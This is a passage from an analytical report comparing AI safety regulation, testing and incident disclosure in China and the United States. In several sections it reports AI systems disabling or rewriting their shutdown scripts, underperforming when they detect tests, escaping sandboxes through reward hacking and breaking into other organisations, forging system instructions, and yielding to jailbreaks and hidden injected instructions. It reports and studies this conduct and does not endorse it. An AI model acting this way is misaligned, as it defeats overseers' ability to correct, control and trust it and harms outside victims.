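*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets very similar tests and took effect in November 2025. It is officially a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to launch. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

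Under the 2025 standard, an assessment includes these steps:

1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover 31 listed risks, and updates them every month.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
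4. It tests the model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse political questions, because the model has to answer many of them in a way that the authorities accept.

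### What the tests look for

The 31 risks fall into five categories.

| Category | Number of risks | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

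Three of the 31 risks are directly political: content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, content that harms national security or China's image, and content that encourages separatism and instability. Two others, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are broad enough to include political speech.

Only one of the 31 risks is mainly about physical harm, and it covers damage to a person's physical or mental health. Two others cover promoting terrorism and promoting violence or pornography. None covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it, and none mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons.

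Chapter 4 of the 2024 document told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so no company had to test for these dangers in order to file. The requirements in the 2025 standard leave out these instructions.

The pass mark is also unsuited to rare but very serious harms, because it counts all bad answers equally. If a company added 20 questions about making weapons to its bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The model could answer all ten with working instructions and still score 99%, as long as it answered everything else well. An error rate of a few percent may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but in a dangerous-capability test even one set of working instructions has to count as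 a serious failure.

Political control seems to affect what Chinese models tell people. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training on text that censors had already filtered. A Lingua Sinica writer found DeepSeek more guarded on political topics than Z.ai or Moonshot, so the rules leave companies some discretion over how cautious their models are.

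The same system could be useful for safety. Companies already have question banks, filters and staff to monitor their models, and the government could add biological weapons to the list of risks with a short amendment. That would help with chatbots that a company runs on its own computers, but much less with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

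### From chatbots to agents

An AI agent can send emails and run code, so it can do damage that a filter on its answers would not catch. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and several other recent documents address this danger more directly than the 2023 measures do, but most of them are not binding.

| Document | Date | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Binding |
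| Rules on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Binding |
| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | Binding |
| Safety standard for generative AI | November 2025 | Advisory, but supports filing |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy document, not a binding regulation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Advisory |
| Safety standard for AI agents | No date announced | Being drafted; would be mandatory |
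| Export controls on AI technology | October 2026 | Draft, but exporters already have to register |

The CAC issued the agent policy with the state planning agency and the industry ministry. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve at detecting, blocking and reversing improper actions by agents. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, treats the policy as a sign of where regulation is heading.

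The mandatory standard would go further. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value will depend on whether companies must show that they can stop an agent or need only a written plan for doing so.

Each version of the governance framework has treated loss of control more seriously than the last. The 2024 version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. Version 3.0 describes incidents that industry reports say have already happened: some models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, while others deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The framework also warns that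 AI may start to improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

Safety researchers in the West have much the same concerns, but the framework also covers many others, such as foreign export controls on chips, which it classes as a safety risk. Version 3.0 clearly covers both the fear that technology will escape human control and the fear that it will escape the control of state and society, although a South Korean commentator in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* argues that the first is an American worry and the second a Chinese one. The commentary also describes the framework's appendix on agents, which would have them managed much like a company's employees. Each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, get a person's approval for risky actions, and lose its credentials when it is retired.

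Although the framework is advisory, it has some practical force because regulators can use it as a benchmark when they judge a company, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But an official at a CAC data centre said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs routine professional testing of safety guardrails and testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. The 2025 standard already requires companies to check their models for backdoors, so the official's remark suggests there is still a gap between what the standard requires and what companies and regulators can do.

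The binding rules on cybersecurity incidents address the problem of officials and companies hiding accidents. Most network operators must report an incident to the provincial regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* (2025). Penalties are heavier when reporting late, reporting falsely or concealing an incident has serious consequences. In the earlier calculation about hidden accidents, this raises F, the extra loss to someone caught concealing one. However, the rules are about cybersecurity in general, so they may not cover a model that deceives its testers without breaking into anything. Reports also go to the authorities, so other developers may never learn from them.

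### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence to export AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said that criminals or hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that it aimed to keep AI under human control, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026).

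The draft also covers the core technology of large models in general, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
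- It has at least two trillion parameters, the internal values that training sets. Four Chinese models did in October, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The second condition would soon cover many more models, because Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). But the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, and technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that companies therefore have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. The rule, which the ministry justifies on safety grounds, could make developers less careful for a few months.

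Public consultation closed on 15 November, according to The News' *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Since the proposal is an export rule, it would not stop anyone from building or using attack-capable AI inside China. Foreign customers could also still use a restricted model over the internet, although the company running it could monitor for misuse and cut off users. Safety is only one of the motives. ChinaTalk sees most of the controls on large models and chips as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and one provision would make it harder for another start-up to move abroad and sell itself, as Manus did.

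### Two cases in favour of control

In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products after the rules took effect in August. This is good evidence that the Chinese government can impose the same delay on a whole industry.

However, the companies were waiting for rules about public services, and those rules did not require tests for dangerous capabilities. The chatbots of 2023 were also too weak to do much serious harm. The delay shows that the government can hold back AI products, but not that it would hold one back because a test found it could help build a weapon.

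The other case is more relevant to serious harm. In November 2026 the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent reduced Hy4's ability to attack systems before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Such precautions were needed, since the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

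These changes came after the export proposal, but the proposal may not have caused them, and the report quotes no company giving it as a reason. Tencent released Hy4 within about six weeks of the proposal. That is enough time to train a finished model to refuse hacking requests, but removing hacking material from the original training data takes much longer, so some of this work may have started before the proposal. Z.ai was already doing security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities before it released GLM-5.3 in August.

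Companies had other reasons to act. Moonshot had been embarrassed when Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at UK AISI, and a widely publicised attack using a Chinese model could lead other countries to ban the model. American companies had been limiting access to their most capable hacking models for months without a comparable law. Still, Chinese officials had been warning about such models since at least early September. Government pressure probably contributed to the changes, but we can't tell how much.

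It is also unclear how well the changes work. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing material about attacks from the training data is a good compromise, but that no method eliminates the risk. Users of open-weight models can try to train the missing abilities back in.

### What the rules leave out

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption helps research, but some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved models in testing. In July, for example, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. If an unreleased Chinese model did the same, the measures would not have required its developer to assess it beforehand. The measures also do not mention publishing a model's weights, although many people abroad get Chinese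 models that way.

China's rules therefore mostly govern services and their content, and put much less weight on how capable a model is or what its developer does with it before launch. The framework includes guidelines for research and development, but they are voluntary.

Economic policy also limits how strict regulators are likely to be. Mint reports that the government's "AI Plus" plan aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Framework 3.0 calls AI development the first priority. The Chinese government is judging a technology it badly wants to succeed, like the Soviet ministry that both designed reactors and approved their safety. Its conflict of interest is less severe, because private companies build the models and regulators can punish them without admitting a mistake of their own.

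### Why Beijing will not slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow their progress so that safeguards could keep up. The Chinese government rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a bid for profit. The Trump administration also rejected it, arguing in part that China would not slow down. Refusing to slow down is therefore not unique to authoritarian governments.

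Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry, asked about the American warnings, called for stronger safeguards against losing control of AI and for the United Nations to lead on global rules. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

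Some of the difference comes from confidence in the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting the people responsible. The Chinese government can do these things faster than most governments, but they would work only if officials learned of the problem in time and the system was still running on computers they controlled. Version 3.0 of the government-backed framework describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts and hid their abilities from testers. Thousands of people outside China also already have copies of Chinese open-weight models.

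Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases. But its behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests to her that it would stop them without telling others what had happened. If she is right, the Chinese public might be somewhat safer afterwards, but foreign developers would learn little about how to avoid the same accident.

### A safety institute that does not test models

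China's counterpart to UK AISI and CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

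The association does give a shared platform to some influential people, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues believe that the association's experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and that they may have influenced Xi's thinking. A network also spares the government from choosing one institution over its rivals.

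Advice cannot replace testing, however. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do, and a government without its own testers has to rely on the developers' account. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment that belonged to the British government. UK AISI's testers could report this without worrying about China's reputation or Moonshot's, much as the American embassy in Beijing could publish air pollution readings that the city would not. Other Chinese bodies may be running their own tests, since the Chinese approach includes outside testing as well as company assessments. Companies differ a great deal in what they publish about their tests.

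### What regulation has cost

Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that China shows a country can have strict AI rules without losing the AI race. He wrote in June 2026 that well-designed regulation can reduce harm while leaving companies free "to compete and to win". Chinese companies have closed much of the gap with American ones since 2023 while following some of the most detailed AI rules in the world. Chinese institutions produced 35 notable models in 2025 and American ones 59, according to Stanford figures cited by Mint.

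Sheehan concedes that testing requirements delayed some early launches and pushed some companies out of generative AI altogether. The second effect is harder to assess because nobody knows what those companies would have built. Mint adds that compliance is easier for rich companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. If new entrants matter most close to the technology frontier, as Aghion and colleagues argue, a rule that discourages them could do more harm as Chinese AI catches up.

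The rules seem to have done little damage so far. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, the year the measures took effect, and still became leading developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax also helped draft the 2025 standard. Their involvement probably makes it more practical, though it may also make it less demanding.

The evidence supports Sheehan's claim about China's existing rules. They don't restrict internal research, and a competent company can pass the required tests without making its model less capable, so we would expect the rules to do little harm at the frontier. For the same reason, China's success is weak evidence about how much harm it would do to require dangerous-capability tests and block the models that failed them, which China has not yet done.

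## Safety testing and incident disclosure at Chinese and American AI companies

Chinese companies give the CAC the test results it requires but don't publish them. Those tests don't cover cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. To judge how dangerous a Chinese model is, outsiders have to rely on whatever else its developer publishes or test the model themselves. Outsiders are in a similar position with American models, but the leading American companies publish much more.

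### What nine Chinese companies published

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models (3.6%). Nine (1.1%) had a result by launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure. The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures too vague to count.

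A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific safety issue, such as harmful answers, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). A general claim that a company had tested a model did not count. Mint reports that DeepSeek says it assesses safety and attacks its own models throughout development, but outsiders cannot learn from such a statement how a particular model performed.

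The low percentage partly reflects how SemiAnalysis counted. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest would therefore score 12.5%, but it would score 100% if it had released only that size. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies, because they name and count their versions differently. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results.

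Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, stresses that the review measured public disclosure, so the companies may have tested many of these models privately. The review gives no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some of their major models, but nobody has counted all their smaller releases in the same way.

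SemiAnalysis also found that by mid-September no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The leading American companies' reports usually cover all three. Differences in how companies count model versions cannot explain this gap.

Disclosing whether a model has been tested for safety matters more when a company publishes the model's weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticises DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without making clear whether it had done such testing. The article says V3.2 is probably not dangerous, but points out that nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates years after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

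### One set of grades for both countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from three countries. A panel of seven experts, including Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, graded each company in the same six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 2026 on 37 indicators. The overall score is an average on the American university scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. The table shows three of the six areas.

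| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
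| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 points and the Chinese companies 0.74. But the best and worst American companies are 2.01 points apart, about twice the gap between the two averages, while the three Chinese companies are within 0.41 points of each other. Nearly all of the American advantage comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three companies based in democracies (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese companies.

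All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review. They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. This category includes tests of harmful answers, privacy and watermarks on AI-generated content, and Chinese law regulates most of these closely. State control may well have improved the behaviour it targets. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers of the previous edition also praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting.

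Like SemiAnalysis, the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, so its panel cannot easily tell a company that tests little from one that publishes little. The institute sent every company a survey to fill some of the gaps. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer, and two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, did not. A few indicators, such as participation in G7 and EU reporting schemes, also favour Western companies. The institute gave its panel a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias.

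A company can get a good grade for publishing its safety tests even if no one else can check them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticizes OpenAI for deciding for itself whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release, and says nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

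### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

Chinese organisations have recently begun to publish their own tests of Chinese models. Fangcun AI, based in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of how agents based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaved. It paid for access through DeepSeek's public service and took no money from DeepSeek.

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests. But when warned only that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced that figure to 2%. In another test, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

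The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly putting its task first rather than trying to survive, as Fangcun's researchers also think. Operators can easily add the instruction, but some won't know that they need to, and a 2% failure rate is high for an emergency safeguard. An American model has shown the same problem. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown, and did so less often when told to allow it.

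DeepSeek itself then paid Concordia AI for an outside assessment of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, designed and ran the tests, and did not let DeepSeek change the findings (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that in 40% of the relevant tests without extra safeguards, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down.

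Concordia AI found that the August version of DeepSeek's model was much safer than the April one and had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. But according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), skilled users could get round the improved safeguards. The assessment appeared more than three months after DeepSeek had released the weights, too late to affect that decision.

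Still, DeepSeek's decision to commission and accept an unflattering report is a real change, and other companies have taken similar steps. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Tencent had Fangcun AI and Alice, an Israeli-American company, review its Hy4 model, and that Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has also run safety tests since 2024.

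These reports are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that authoritarian control suppresses bad news. Two Beijing organisations published embarrassing findings about the country's best-known AI company, and there is no sign so far that anyone has punished them. But the Chinese government has been warning about losing control of AI, so this may be a fairly safe subject to publish on. We would learn more if a Chinese tester published something that embarrassed the government, such as evidence that a regulator had approved a dangerous model.

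Good behaviour in tests may also be misleading. Fangcun AI said V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found the same ability in several leading Chinese and Western models, including some from DeepSeek and Meta.

### How the public learns about incidents

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting website Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI had been testing them on cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from other systems. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

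Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that the agents first got out through an internal software installation tool that had internet access. OpenAI identified a main cause as reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended.

The public therefore heard about the break-in from the victim before the developer knew it was responsible. The Australian government later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a public health portal. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, but its 30 July announcement covered break-ins at three organisations during tests dating back to April. The American record is reasonably open, but much of that openness comes from victims who were free to speak. There may be more cases, as a former OpenAI board member suggested in Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's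 Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026).

A short calculation shows why it helps to have several routes to disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a serious incident the developer has a 50% chance of going public, the victim 60%, and an employee or journalist 20%. If these chances are independent, the public hears about the incident with probability

1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.84

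If a country's institutions halve the chances that the developer, the victim and the press will each disclose an incident, to 25%, 30% and 10%, the chance that at least one discloses it falls from 84% to about 53%, or 1 − (0.75 × 0.7 × 0.9). This assumes the three chances are independent. Where one authority can silence all three together, they are not, and the total could be much lower.

Colville argues that disclosure by both developers and victims is less reliable in China, where companies have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. No Chinese developer has announced that its agents broke into another organisation. This may be because it hasn't happened, since Chinese models are still worse at hacking, but we would also have less reason to expect an announcement if it had.

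Z.ai's record shows how disclosure can move from the public to the state. The company used to keep a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found in software, and said it listed only those that were already public. It later removed the ledger and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Companies everywhere normally keep a flaw secret until someone fixes it, but that cannot be why Z.ai removed entries for flaws that were already public. We don't know whether officials asked it to remove them. The ledger covered flaws in other people's software, so its removal is only indirect evidence of how Z.ai would handle an accident of its own.

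Colville's survey shows that Chinese developers are more candid in their technical papers. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all described agents using their sandbox's internet access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek, which gave the most detail, reported that its model found another way to reach a code-sharing site after losing access, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax discussed reward hacking but did not say whether its agents had ever tried to leave the sandbox.

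None of these papers describes an agent escaping from a properly secured sandbox or harming another organisation. The papers are useful to engineers elsewhere, who may face the same problems. But each company chooses what to include in its papers and publishes them when it releases a model, so they are a poor substitute for prompt incident reports.

### Disclosure duties and whistleblowers

The main American law on AI safety testing and incident disclosure is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which probably excludes every Chinese developer so far. Its strictest duties apply only to covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

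| | China | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety tests | No general duty | Large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model |
| Reporting serious incidents | To the authorities, usually within four hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
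| Telling the public about an incident | No general duty | No general duty, but the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| Protecting AI whistleblowers | No law specific to AI | Protects employees who work on serious risks |

China's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, and California defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a company and injured nobody might not qualify, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face even to the state.

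New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. No comprehensive federal law requires public disclosure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* describes an order by President Trump that aims to override state AI laws. However, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government's new Super Intelligence Force told one of its officials to set up incident reporting.

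The contrast is clearer in protections for employees. Under California's SB 53, employees responsible for managing serious risks may report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect most other staff, or anyone who goes to the press.

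American companies can still discourage people from speaking. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable as written, but Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #190* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October without a good explanation. We don't know whether the researchers had raised safety concerns.

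The institute found no clear whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. China's 2023 rules allow users to complain to regulators about an AI service. Regulators might well welcome an engineer's report that a company was breaking the rules, but warning anyone else is riskier. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An AI engineer who knew of his case would have good reason to hesitate before warning other developers.

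### Whether the political system explains the gap

Company size does not explain the difference in published testing well. DeepSeek has few staff, but Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in the world and scored almost the same as Z.ai. xAI has far more money than most Chinese start-ups and scored below both Alibaba and Z.ai.

A shortage of computing power is also a weak explanation for limited safety testing and disclosure by Chinese developers. The lack of chips may limit their safety research, but testing a finished model takes little computing power compared with training it, and publishing the results costs almost nothing. Fangcun AI was able to run 34 such tests through a public service.

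Chinese companies have reasons to keep some things secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek did not name the chips it used to train V4, which American officials claim were smuggled. But DeepSeek publishes its weights and explains its training methods more fully than most American companies do, so general secrecy does not explain why it says so little about dangerous capabilities.

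Whether a model is open-weight accounts for more of the difference in behavior than which country it comes from. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers models from both countries. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, hidden instructions from an attacker took over an open-weight model from Nvidia, an American company, 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst for reward hacking. But some closed models also reward-hacked often. xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

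Earlier tests found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak than American ones. In 2025 CAISI tried well-known jailbreaks on several models. DeepSeek's gave harmful answers 95–100% of the time and the American ones 5–12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Open release does not explain the gap, because the American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without the filters on the company's own website. But Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that simple jailbreaks on that website also easily produced instructions for making weapons.

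OpenAI released a safer open-weight model in 2025, so DeepSeek could have done so too. China's detailed regulation did not make DeepSeek do this, which is consistent with the required tests being weak on rare but serious harms. DeepSeek's improvement between April and August 2026 suggests that the safety gap was partly a matter of priorities and is not permanent.

Distance from the technology frontier is the best rival explanation for how much companies publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and get the best grades, while companies further behind get lower grades in all three countries. A company whose model can do nothing new has less reason to look for new dangers and faces fewer questions from journalists and governments.

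But distance from the frontier cannot fully explain the difference in disclosure. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable at its release in April 2026 as GPT-5, and OpenAI had published tests of GPT-5's biological and hacking abilities at launch. Concordia AI's results for V4 Pro, the first to cover such a range of dangers, came seven months after DeepSeek first released it. DeepSeek therefore disclosed much less than OpenAI did about a model of similar ability. V4 Pro is also an open-weight model, which DeepSeek cannot take back. This weakens the defense it could offer that other models could already do the same things by April.

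Mistral, which scored lowest, is based in a democracy with some of the world's strictest AI rules, so democracy is not enough to make a company publish safety tests. The index includes only three Chinese companies, too few to show whether autocracy prevents companies from doing so. No Chinese company has been in Anthropic's or OpenAI's position at the frontier, so we don't know how one would behave there. The political system probably matters more for incident disclosure, because a company anywhere can choose to publish a test, but victims and employees who contradict a company need the protection of independent courts and a free press.

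### Whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that a Chinese lead in AI would mean less effort to prevent loss of control. Most research on the problem has come from Western countries, and they believe fewer people in China understand it well. Since the United States is ahead now, they also expect any Chinese lead would be small, and that neither country would then dare to slow down.

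The grades support part of this argument. In the index's section on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people, all three Chinese companies got an F, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. By this measure, a Chinese lead would look worse than an Anthropic lead but no worse than an xAI lead.

A developer in either country that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work before a rival catches up. The point about racing is therefore a reason to prefer a large lead to a small one. It is a reason to prefer an American lead only if American companies would use the time for safety work, and they have been weakening their promises to do so.

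Concern about loss of control is also spreading in China. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a public monitor run by Concordia AI that covers models from 15 developers worldwide. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that ByteDance has a new safety department. In September Yi Zeng wrote in a Communist Party newspaper for officials that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. He compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl and warned against covering up problems. In November the government said that advanced models were showing signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival. But Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the company's goal is superintelligence, including AI that improves itself.

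State control could reduce racing among AI developers in China, especially if the government put them under one authority, but outsiders would probably see less of their work. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways Beijing might handle a hypothetical Chinese model with very strong hacking abilities. Beijing could let the company release the model with little interference, give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries, so that everyone else heard only rumours.

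Under the last of these, Fangcun AI could not buy access to the model and foreign institutes could not download it. Criminals could not download it either, so the model might be less likely to help them. But almost nobody except its own engineers and a few officials could notice if it were getting out of control.

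## State pressure on AI companies in the United States

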